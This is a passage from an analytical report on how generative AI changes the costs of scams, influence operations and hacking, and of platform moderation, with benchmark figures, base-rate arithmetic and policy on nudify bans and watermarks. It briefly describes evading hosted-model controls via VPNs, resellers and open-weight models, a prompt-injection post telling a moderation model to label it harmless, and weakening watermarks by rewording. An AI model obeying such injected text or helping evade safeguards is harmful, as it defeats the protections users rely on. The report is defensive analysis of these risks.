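Suppose that each scam attempt costs $1.00, half of it for content, and that each success brings in $500. The scammer breaks even at a success rate of 0.2 per cent, or one victim in every 500 attempts. If AI cuts the cost of content by 90 per cent, from $0.50 to $0.05, the total falls only to $0.55 and the break-even success rate to 0.11 per cent, or about one victim in 900. A better or cheaper model could then save at most another $0.05 per attempt on content, because the other steps account for over 90 per cent of the remaining cost.

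In general, if an attack costs *c*, content makes up a share *s* of that cost, and AI cuts the price of content by a fraction *r*, the new cost is *c*(1 − *sr*). For the teenager with the fake photograph, *s* is close to 1, so the total cost falls by nearly the same fraction as the price of content. If most of a scam's budget goes to accounts and moving money, *s* is small and AI lowers the total cost only slightly.

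The invented scam also shows how defenders can offset the saving from AI without working out whether AI wrote a message. Suppose a scammer only just broke even before AI, with a success rate of 0.2 per cent. A platform could cancel out the whole saving by raising the cost of accounts and delivery from $0.50 to $0.95 per attempt. A filter that blocked 45 per cent of the messages would have the same effect, as would banks that stopped 45 per cent of the payments.

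Delivery and collection also limit how many attempts a scammer can make, so a profitable scam can still be small. If a platform closes each account after 50 messages, a scammer with 100 accounts can send 5,000 messages before needing more accounts, even if a model could write a million.

The example leaves out two things that help the attacker. AI may raise the success rate as well as lower the cost, and doubling the success rate helps as much as halving the cost of every step. Lower costs also make poorer victims worth approaching. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, the scammer used to need $500 from each victim to break even, and now needs $275.

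Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make a similar argument about hacking. Many companies have got away with weak security because attacking them wasn't worth a criminal's time. They start from the same break-even rule, but add that many steps of an attack required skilled people, and there were too few of them. The risk of arrest deterred some, and well-paid software jobs drew away other potential hackers. If AI can do the skilled work, criminals can attack companies they used to ignore.

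It's hard to put real prices into the formula, so the direction of the change is much easier to establish than its size. According to a footnote in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, the highest estimates of what offensive cyber operations cost are about a million times the lowest.

### What AI developers have caught

OpenAI has mostly found attackers adding AI to old kinds of operation, which suggests that AI has not made whole attacks cheap. If it had, one would expect new kinds of operation that need few people. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) covers OpenAI's October 2025 report, which described attackers fitting AI into their existing tools instead of building new methods around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly reports that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social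 media accounts. Some operations also remain large. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider effort, which OpenAI judged to be "resource-intensive".

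The most detailed recent cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, which covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The comments were easy to produce, but the operators had no audience for them, whereas the articles reached the outlets' existing readers.

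The Russian campaign relied even less on AI-made content. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people to do genuine research, apparently without telling them whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But AI-made fakes were a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

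One of those reports described what may be the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI has found. Its Russian operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. Most of this depended on choosing the right lie and getting a school to believe it.

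Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did help the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for them a few years ago. In terms of the formula, AI raised their success rate with editors.

These reports are also a biased sample. OpenAI can only catch people who use its own models, so anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer would never appear in such a report. It is also more likely to catch careless people. The Russians gave themselves away partly by having ChatGPT write up their achievements, including some they falsely claimed.

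### Faster and cheaper break-ins

Hacking differs from scams and propaganda because a hacker can do most of the work from a laptop, so AI can take over work that makes up a larger share of the cost. If that share is 80 per cent and AI does the work for a tenth of the price, the total cost falls by 72 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the invented scam example.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes how attackers used software built for testing an organisation's own defences to let AI models search for weaknesses and exploit them. The software was faster and more thorough than people working without such tools, learned from its failures immediately,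 and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. For now, the attacks are also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect.

The attackers' methods were old, but their lower costs were enough to increase the number of attacks. An exposed key to a company's systems might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an attacker can now find it in minutes. The break-even rule predicts this increase even if attackers' motives stay the same. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) treats AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want.

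### How much time controls on hosted models buy

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. These controls make attacks harder, but attackers have ways around them. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location. The NCSC also found attackers buying access to hosted models from illegal resellers.

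Downloading an open-weight model is the more lasting way around the controls. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that these models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. A hosted model's refusal therefore stops a determined attacker only until some downloadable model can do the same job.

Recent estimates put that delay at between two and seven months. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared the hacking ability of AI models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That was between the scores of OpenAI models from March (157) and April (162), so it was six to seven months behind. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

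Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of ability instead. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

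The gap may also be closing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in mid-2026 and found open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. All of these estimates measure the gap from models that developers had released or at least announced. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give defenders more time if the companies gave them early access.

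For much online abuse, though, the delay hardly matters, because open-weight models can already do what is needed, such as writing a believable message in Indonesian. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use the term "performance ceiling" for the point where better models add little. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so the newest one has little advantage over an old one. Scam messages and fake photographs are probably close to their ceiling too. The delay of a few months still matters for harder tasks, such as finding flaws in well-defended software or running a long operation without human help.

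### Whether defenders get a head start

Pilz and colleagues also give the main argument for optimism. Training an AI model to a given standard gets cheaper over time because chips and training methods improve. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. They call one result the access effect, which is that more people can afford a given ability each year. They call another the performance effect, which is that the companies that spend the most can get a better model for the same money. Those companies therefore reach each new ability first and can use it to build defences before weaker models catch up. Releasing a model's weights shortens the time they have to do this, because other people can then use the model without paying to train it.

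There are signs of this in software. In a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month.

However, a fix only helps people who install it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* points out that defenders also can't give AI as much freedom as attackers can. A defender's AI may shut down the defender's own network by mistake, whereas an attacker whose AI fails can usually try again. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects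 attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

The head start is even less useful against scams and harassment. Once a company fixes a software flaw, attackers with a better model can't exploit that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. No such fix can stop a lonely person from trusting a stranger, so defenders have to keep checking messages and accounts for as long as the attacks continue. Most of the companies with the best models also don't do this work. Google and Meta run large platforms and develop their own AI, but a small dating app or a child safety hotline has to wait until somebody gives it access to a better model or sells it one at a price it can afford.

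## What generative AI does to the cost of moderation

A platform has to check new posts and messages every day, so the price of each check largely determines how much protection it can afford. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made careful checks much cheaper. Moderation as a whole is still expensive, because a platform has to look through all the harmless posts to find the harmful ones and needs people to deal with the mistakes.

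### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a video to a large platform, software first compares it with lists of known abusive files, which costs almost nothing. A classifier then estimates how likely the video is to break each rule. If the score is very high, the platform may remove the video at once. Videos with low scores stay up, and those in between go to a human reviewer. A user whose video is removed can usually appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the number of appeals for each kind of violation and the number of posts the company later restored.

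*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that most front-line reviewers must follow written rules rather than their own judgment. This keeps thousands of people consistent, but policy writers have to add a clause for every awkward case. In 2010, Dave Willner and about a dozen colleagues at Facebook deleted posts by hand using a one-page checklist, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* Meta's policy now has more than 26,000 words, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). The policy of Bluesky, a much smaller social network, has about 3,000.

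Every change to the rules means retraining reviewers and labelling new examples for classifiers. Willner said in 2024 that this could take months, whereas a scammer can rewrite a script in an afternoon.

### Changing a rule by editing text

A language model can take the rule itself as input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that combines an instruction, the text of the policy and the post. The model returns a probability that the post breaks the policy, and the platform sets the threshold for acting. If a dating app finds that scammers have started asking for gift cards, it can add a sentence to the policy and apply it the same day, whereas teaching this to a classifier would require a new set of labelled messages.

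That only works if the model applies the written rule rather than a general sense of what looks offensive. Chakrabarti and Willner, now at the company Zentropi, trained a small open-weight model, CoPE, to do this. They wrote several policies on each subject, from permissive to very strict, and labelled the same posts under each one. A post could therefore be a violation in one training example and acceptable in another, and the model could label both correctly only by using the policy.

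The policies had to be unambiguous for this to work. The team had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, then used an automated tool to label posts under both wordings. Where the labels differed, people reviewed the post and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels nearly always matched. The test is useful for any platform's rules, since a rule that gives different results when reworded will probably confuse human reviewers too.

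On hate speech, CoPE had an F1 score of 91 per cent, against 87 per cent for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful posts that the model flags). On harassment, CoPE scored only 73 per cent, but GPT-4o scored far lower. Most of the test data came from CoPE's developers, and the two models tied at 84 per cent on an outside set of hate speech. CoPE answers in under a fifth of a second and runs on a single graphics card, so a small platform could afford to run it.

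CoPE outputs only a yes or a no. Other models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, also give reasons. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) says that gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from October 2025, reasons from whatever policy the user supplies. Reasons would help users, because most platforms explain their removals badly or not at all, and would also let outsiders audit the decisions. But reasons take longer to generate, and a plausible reason doesn't prove that the decision was right.

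Many open-weight safety models can't apply a new policy, or apply it poorly, because their developers trained them on a fixed list of harms, usually to screen conversations with chatbots. One of them, Qwen3Guard, has a category for "Politically Sensitive Topics", so a platform that uses it unchanged adopts its developer's idea of what is politically sensitive.

### How accurate the models are

The best public test of language models on ordinary social media posts is ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues built from 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and images. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. A thousand of the posts were a random sample of the whole network, and the researchers judged 2.7 per cent of those harmful. The table shows the models' results on this random sample when they were given Bluesky's full policy.

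| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, open-weight safety model) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini caught two-thirds of the harmful posts, but nearly half of the posts it flagged were harmless. Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software with human moderators, flagged no harmless posts but missed almost nine in ten harmful ones. This may be partly deliberate, since a platform can choose to act only on the clearest cases to avoid wrongful removals. The sample also included only about 27 harmful posts, so a single post changes recall by almost four percentage points, and Bluesky's perfect precision is based on a handful of flags.

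The models did better with more detailed instructions. When they had only a short description of each category, they flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. Giving Gemini examples of past decisions worked about as well as giving it the rules but cost nearly three times as much, because the model had to process all the example images with every post.

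Llama Guard's poor result shows that calling a model a "safety model" doesn't guarantee good performance. The general-purpose model Meta made it from scored 0.44 on the same posts with the same policy. Another safety model, Shieldstral, caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged a third of the random sample.

Some decisions counted as errors may not be wrong. Gemma and another open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, usually gave the same label, and when they didn't, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers separately judged which model had made the better decision in those cases, and their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They had reached 0.81 when labelling the whole collection, so people agree much less about the posts that divide the models than about posts in general.

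### Models and reviewers compared on price

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy and cost of models and professional reviewers in brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from videos the advertiser dislikes. It used 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Models and reviewers saw at most the first minute of each video.

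The human reviewers scored an F1 of 0.98 and cost $974, or about 65 cents a video. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the best value among the models, scored 0.91 and cost $28, or just under 2 cents a video. The reviewers cost about 35 times as much, but the reported figures imply that they wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the safe videos, compared with roughly 17 per cent for the model. The models are now old, so the gap in accuracy has probably narrowed. The comparison may also overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because the correct answers came from the same review team, after a senior colleague had checked a sample.

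Evidence on languages other than English is thin. Levi and colleagues found that the models generally did worse in them. Every model classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco, apparently because of the word "addiction". Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in American English. Meta advertises very wide coverage, and the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reported that its AI supports 98 per cent of the languages spoken online. A model may support a language without moderating it well, but even a mediocre model may be an improvement if a platform has no reviewers for that language.

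### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100,000, are harmful. A model catches 95 per cent of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Because 99.9 million posts are harmless, the model flags 999,000 of them by mistake, and more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. The table also shows the results for a false-positive rate ten times lower, and what it would cost to have a person check every flag at 65 cents each, the price per video of Levi and colleagues' reviewers.

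| | 1% of harmless posts flagged | 0.1% of harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Precision | About 9% | About 49% |
| Human checks per day | About $711,000 | About $127,000 |

This is the base-rate problem. When harm is rare, even a small error rate on harmless posts produces more false alarms than correct flags. In ModerationBench, Gemini's precision fell as harmful posts became rarer. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84 per cent were harmful and precision was 0.88. Among unmoderated posts that resembled them, 35 per cent were harmful and precision was 0.80. In the random sample, precision was 0.55. The posts also differed in difficulty, but a lower rate of harm would reduce precision even if they had not.

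A precision figure therefore means little without knowing how common harmful posts were in the test. In the random sample, Gemini wrongly flagged between 1 and 2 per cent of the harmless posts. If it did the same on a platform where only one post in a thousand was harmful, its precision would be around 4 or 5 per cent.

A platform can reduce false alarms by acting only on higher scores, but it then misses more harmful posts. To reduce both errors, it needs a better model, clearer rules or a second check.

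### Putting a cheap filter first

TikTok has made a large model affordable for moderation by filtering videos before the model sees them. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a cheap program compares each new video with a bank of known bad ones and passes on only those that look similar. This removes 97.5 per cent of the traffic, and a language model that can also process video examines the rest. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the number of automatic actions rose by 41 per cent and precision improved by 19 per cent. The language model needed only 2 per cent of the human-labelled data that the older classifier had used. The researchers all work for TikTok, but they measured the system on real traffic.

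The savings are large at current prices. Running Gemini 3.5 with the full policy on all 4,000 posts in ModerationBench cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that rate, moderating 100 million posts a day would cost about $1.2 million a day. If a filter first removed 97.5 per cent of them, the cost would fall to about $31,000, plus the cost of running the filter. A platform could also run its own copies of Gemma. At the speed Majumdar and colleagues measured, 49 posts a minute, it would need about 1,400 copies running continuously without a filter and about 35 with one.

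The filter also reduces the base-rate problem. Suppose it passes on 95 per cent of the harmful posts. The language model then receives 2.5 million posts, of which 95,000 are harmful, or nearly 4 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If it still catches 95 per cent of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it makes 90,250 correct flags and about 24,000 wrong ones, so precision rises from 9 to 79 per cent. The 1 per cent rate is optimistic, because the harmless posts that get past the filter are the ones that look suspicious. If the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, precision is only 43 per cent.

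The two checks together let through 9,750 harmful posts a day, compared with 5,000 when the language model reviews every post. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss violations. A new kind of scam that doesn't resemble anything in the bank will never reach the language model, however good that model is.

These figures allow a rough comparison between a platform's costs and a scammer's. When one post in a thousand is harmful, checking everything with Gemini costs $12 per harmful post, while a scam attempt in the earlier invented example cost $0.55 once AI had made the content cheap. Filtering posts first lowers the model's cost to about $0.31 per harmful post, less than the scammer spends. But having people check all the flags adds about $0.74 in the optimistic case, for a total of around $1.05. The exact ratio isn't meaningful because the comparison mixes real prices with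 invented ones. It does suggest that once a filter is in place, most of the remaining cost is human review, which gives platforms a strong reason to cut it.

A platform may not need the most expensive model for routine posts. *GMP* (2026), which tested moderation under changing rules, found that mid-sized models could handle most ordinary traffic at a much lower price.

### When to ask a person

A platform can also save money by sending human reviewers only the cases the model is likely to get wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, much simpler model trained to predict the language model's mistakes. It uses the probabilities behind each answer, the confidence the language model reports, and two extra answers the language model may give, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear rule. A senior reviewer can then take the cases with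 missing evidence, while unclear rules go back to the policy writers.

If a human review costs *r*, an undetected mistake costs *m*, and the model has a probability *e* of being wrong, a review is worthwhile when *e* is greater than *r*/*m*, assuming the reviewer gets it right. In Bachar and colleagues' experiments, *r*/*m* was about 0.64, so under a strict reading of the rule, a person would review a decision only when the model was more likely to be wrong than right.

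That number is based on an estimate of how much business a company loses when mistakes drive customers away. Counting the harm to users instead would give a very different answer. If a mistake lets through a scam that costs someone $500, a 65-cent review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.13 per cent. But a company that doesn't have to pay the $500 may, from its own point of view, sensibly skip nearly all of those reviews.

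The method also needs reliable estimates of *e*, which some models provide better than others. Bachar and colleagues found that asking the language model to reason step by step made it overconfident. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models that return probabilities directly instead of writing text. In several settings, one model's confidence was good enough to choose posts for human review, though its probabilities were often inaccurate. The other model's confidence was less useful.

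### What platforms report

Meta is the clearest case of a large platform replacing reviewers with language models. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement across its apps over the next few years. It said it would rely less on outside contractors and use AI for repetitive reviews of graphic content and for areas such as scams, where attackers keep changing tactics, in a passage quoted by Social Media Today. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, including those on account appeals and reports to the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

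Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a system that found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. The average gain is much smaller. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta said in November 2026 its latest tests showed AI making 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and finding 10 per cent more violations. Platforms publicise their best category, so the averages are the better guide.

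Meta's enforcement precision averaged around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram in the first half of 2026, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. That precision is far higher than the single model's in the base-rate example, as one would expect of a system with several checks, but it doesn't measure how much harmful material Meta missed.

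That requires knowing the prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company has started using AI to help measure this too. If the models that measure prevalence miss the same posts as the models that remove posts for breaking the rules, those posts will also be missing from the statistics. Having people regularly check a random sample would reveal the problem.

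A few unnamed Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a less favourable account. They said that the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, that it removed posts it should have left up, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta disputes that its moderation is in trouble. Both accounts can be partly true, since a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still make more of them in Swahili or Burmese.

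### What the models miss

Most tests give the model one post at a time, though a post's meaning often depends on its context. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a reply may be rude only in light of the conversation, that the harmful material may be behind a link, and that recognising spam requires looking at activity across the platform. A platform could give the model all this context, but the more it includes, the more expensive each check becomes.

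Words whose meaning depends on the speaker are especially difficult for models to moderate. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether models could tell hateful uses of slurs from reclaimed ones, in which members of the insulted group use the words among themselves. Agreement with human annotators varied by slur and was sometimes worse than chance. WildGuard, an open-weight safety model, never did better than chance. General-purpose models had no consistent advantage over specialised ones. These mistakes affect the people whom rules against hate speech are supposed to protect.

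A model's accuracy also drifts after launch, as users invent slang and attackers reword whatever the platform blocks. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderation models stayed overconfident when posts no longer resembled their training data. Editing the policy is a quick remedy, but Majumdar and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how such edits change the models' decisions in practice. Retesting the model on a fixed set of labelled posts after each edit would be prudent, since a sentence about gift cards might change its decisions on posts about birthdays.

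Using language models for moderation has also given attackers a new target. In an attack called prompt injection, a post can contain text meant for the model, such as an instruction to label the post harmless. A classifier that only produces a score doesn't follow instructions in the same way.

Appeals are supposed to correct the remaining errors, but they work only if someone has time to review them. If the platform in the base-rate example removed everything the model flagged, and one in a hundred of the wrongly accused users appealed, it would receive about 10,000 justified appeals a day. The same language model could review them, but it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

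### Reviewers' health and jobs

The strongest argument for automation, apart from price, is that moderation harms reviewers. Many are poorly paid contractors who look at violence and abuse all day, and some suffer lasting psychological damage. Sullivan and Badiei spent much of 2024 discussing AI with a dozen digital companies. In *Between Hype and Hesitancy* (2024), they expected AI to shield reviewers from especially traumatic material without replacing them wholesale. The experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops also hoped that AI could do the initial sorting of child abuse and extremist material. Reviewers can't be traumatised by a video they never have to open, although neither group measured whether reviewers' health improved.

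But some of the exposure to harmful material shifts to the people who help train and test the models. Just Security notes that OpenAI used an outsourcing firm in Kenya to label tens of thousands of passages, some describing child abuse and torture, to train software to recognise them. A child safety expert told Kelley and colleagues that testing a model's safeguards was hard because it meant thinking like an abuser and then seeing the model produce what an abuser would want.

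Platforms can use language models to spare reviewers the worst material and reserve them for difficult cases. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes how Meta uses these models to clear harmless posts from the review queue so that reviewers can concentrate on likely violations. But platforms can also use the models to employ fewer people, which is what the hate and harassment experts feared.

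Language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta by mid-2026, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. For some types of content, the company aimed to replace 90% by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources thought the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI, but Meta denies this. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes an employee who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

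TikTok is making similar cuts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at TikTok and Meta have affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, though both are also moving some of the work elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed TikTok moderators are contesting the cuts.

Nobody outside these companies can tell whether they have cut too many moderators. Half as many might be enough if the models clear the easy half of the cases, but the remaining cases are harder and take longer. One workshop expert had once wanted software to take 95 per cent of cases, but came to see that moderators enjoy the easy decisions and that new ones learn the rules from them. If software takes all the easy cases, new moderators will have to start with the hardest ones.

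## Telling harmful use from ordinary use

An easy check helps only if harmful use differs from ordinary use in a way the check can detect. In Jervis's theory, peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming each other once everyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Online, the difference could lie in the AI tools, in what people post and do, or in the measures that platforms and governments take against abuse.

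### Tools that both sides use

The scammers in Cambodia whom OpenAI caught used its models to write to their victims, and Majumdar and colleagues tested another of the company's models as a moderator. Both uses rely on a model's ability to recognize how a trustworthy stranger sounds, which lets it imitate one or detect someone else's imitation. Hacking tools also serve both attackers and defenders, and the AI-assisted break-ins of autumn 2026 relied on testing software that defenders use.

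Banning general-purpose models would also take them away from defenders, so developers try to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This is easiest when attackers and defenders need different tasks done. A child safety hotline may need to sort reports, translate a predator's slang or summarise a long conversation. An abuser wants new sexual images or advice on approaching a child. A developer can block requests to produce abusive material and still allow much of the hotline's analysis of existing material.

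Blocking the whole subject is simpler, but it also locks out the hotline and can push it towards open-weight models, as experts told Kelley and colleagues. If abusers already use such models, the safeguard hinders the defender more than the attacker.

Attackers and defenders sometimes want the same output. A bank may request fifty realistic scam messages to test its filter, and a scammer may request them to send to victims. The developer can then tell the two apart only by checking who the customer is, and can give vetted defenders a model that refuses less. Vetting works better for a large bank than for a three-person charity in a country where the developer has no staff. Vetted accounts also become targets for theft and resale.

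### Banning single-purpose tools

Jervis's test for tanks was whether an aggressor would need them even if the other side had none. "Nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, clearly meet that test.

The European Union banned such tools in 2026 by amending its AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states' governments added the ban to the European Commission's original proposal in March 2026, with nudify apps and AI-generated child abuse material in mind, and the European Parliament put forward a similar one. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

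Drafting a ban that didn't cover every image generator was hard. Under the European Union's final text, a company may not sell or release a system intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A general-purpose system falls under the ban only if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the system also lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the forbidden material.

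These conditions divide responsibility for open-weight models fairly sensibly. A developer who releases an image model with no safeguards that makes fake nudes on request could be liable. If somebody else has to retrain the model before it will produce them, the developer has a much better defence. But "significant" modification is a vague term, and removing a safeguard will probably take less work as tools improve.

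Some lawful uses of AI resemble nudify apps. The EU text allows virtual fitting rooms, medical simulations, and realistic nude images when the person depicted has explicitly consented. It also lets testers check whether a system can produce CSAM, where national law gives them a defence. Without that exception, people could be committing a crime by generating CSAM while trying to make a model safe.

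A ban can remove an app from app stores, advertisements and payment services, but it can't delete a model from someone's computer. So it will do more to stop a teenager who wants a quick fake of a classmate than an abuser who is willing to spend a weekend setting up software. That could still prevent a lot of harm, although it is too early to have evidence. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, is sceptical of the bans in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) and objects that the same law delayed other safeguards, including key duties for high-risk AI systems.

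The United States has focused on publication rather than on the tools used to make intimate images, although banning those tools can prevent the images from being made. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Watermarks, signed metadata and detectors

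A platform that can't control which tool somebody used can look for traces of the tool in the result. One such trace is a watermark, a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method for text in 2023. Before choosing each word, the model uses the previous word to divide its vocabulary at random into two lists, "green" and "red", and then slightly favours the green words. Readers don't notice, but a program that can reconstruct the lists can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

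If half the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary text of *T* words should contain about *T*/2 green ones. For a text with *G* green words, the program calculates

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

A high *z* means that the count is unlikely to be chance. If 140 words out of 200 are green, *z* is about 5.7, and fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would have that many green words. If somebody rewords half the text, the expected count falls to about 120 and *z* to 2.8. About one in 350 unmarked texts would score that high, so a platform that labeled texts at that threshold and checked 100 million human-written posts of this length a day would wrongly label more than a quarter of a million of them. Short texts are harder to classify. About one in 17 unmarked messages of 20 words would have at least 14 green words by chance, and the first message of a romance scam may be no longer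 than that.

Image watermarks spread small changes over many pixels so that some of the changes survive cropping and compression. A watermark in any medium only helps if the developer adds it and the platform can read it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often skip the step that adds the mark, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a picture is genuine. People can also try to copy a watermark onto a real photograph to make it look fake.

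With signed metadata, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made the file, together with a hash of the contents, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. A forger can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The hash is stricter than the ones platforms use to find copies of abusive images, because changing a single pixel breaks the match.

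Removing the record is much easier than forging it. A screenshot doesn't carry the original's metadata, and many services strip metadata from uploads. A valid signature proves only who signed the record. If someone uses a trustworthy camera to photograph a fake on a screen, the photograph will still be correctly signed.

AI-content detectors are classifiers that learn from examples of genuine and generated files, so they don't need cooperation from a generator's developers and can in principle detect the output of any model. But they learn the traces left by the generators in their training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. Resizing and compression can also erase these traces, and most platforms do both to uploaded pictures.

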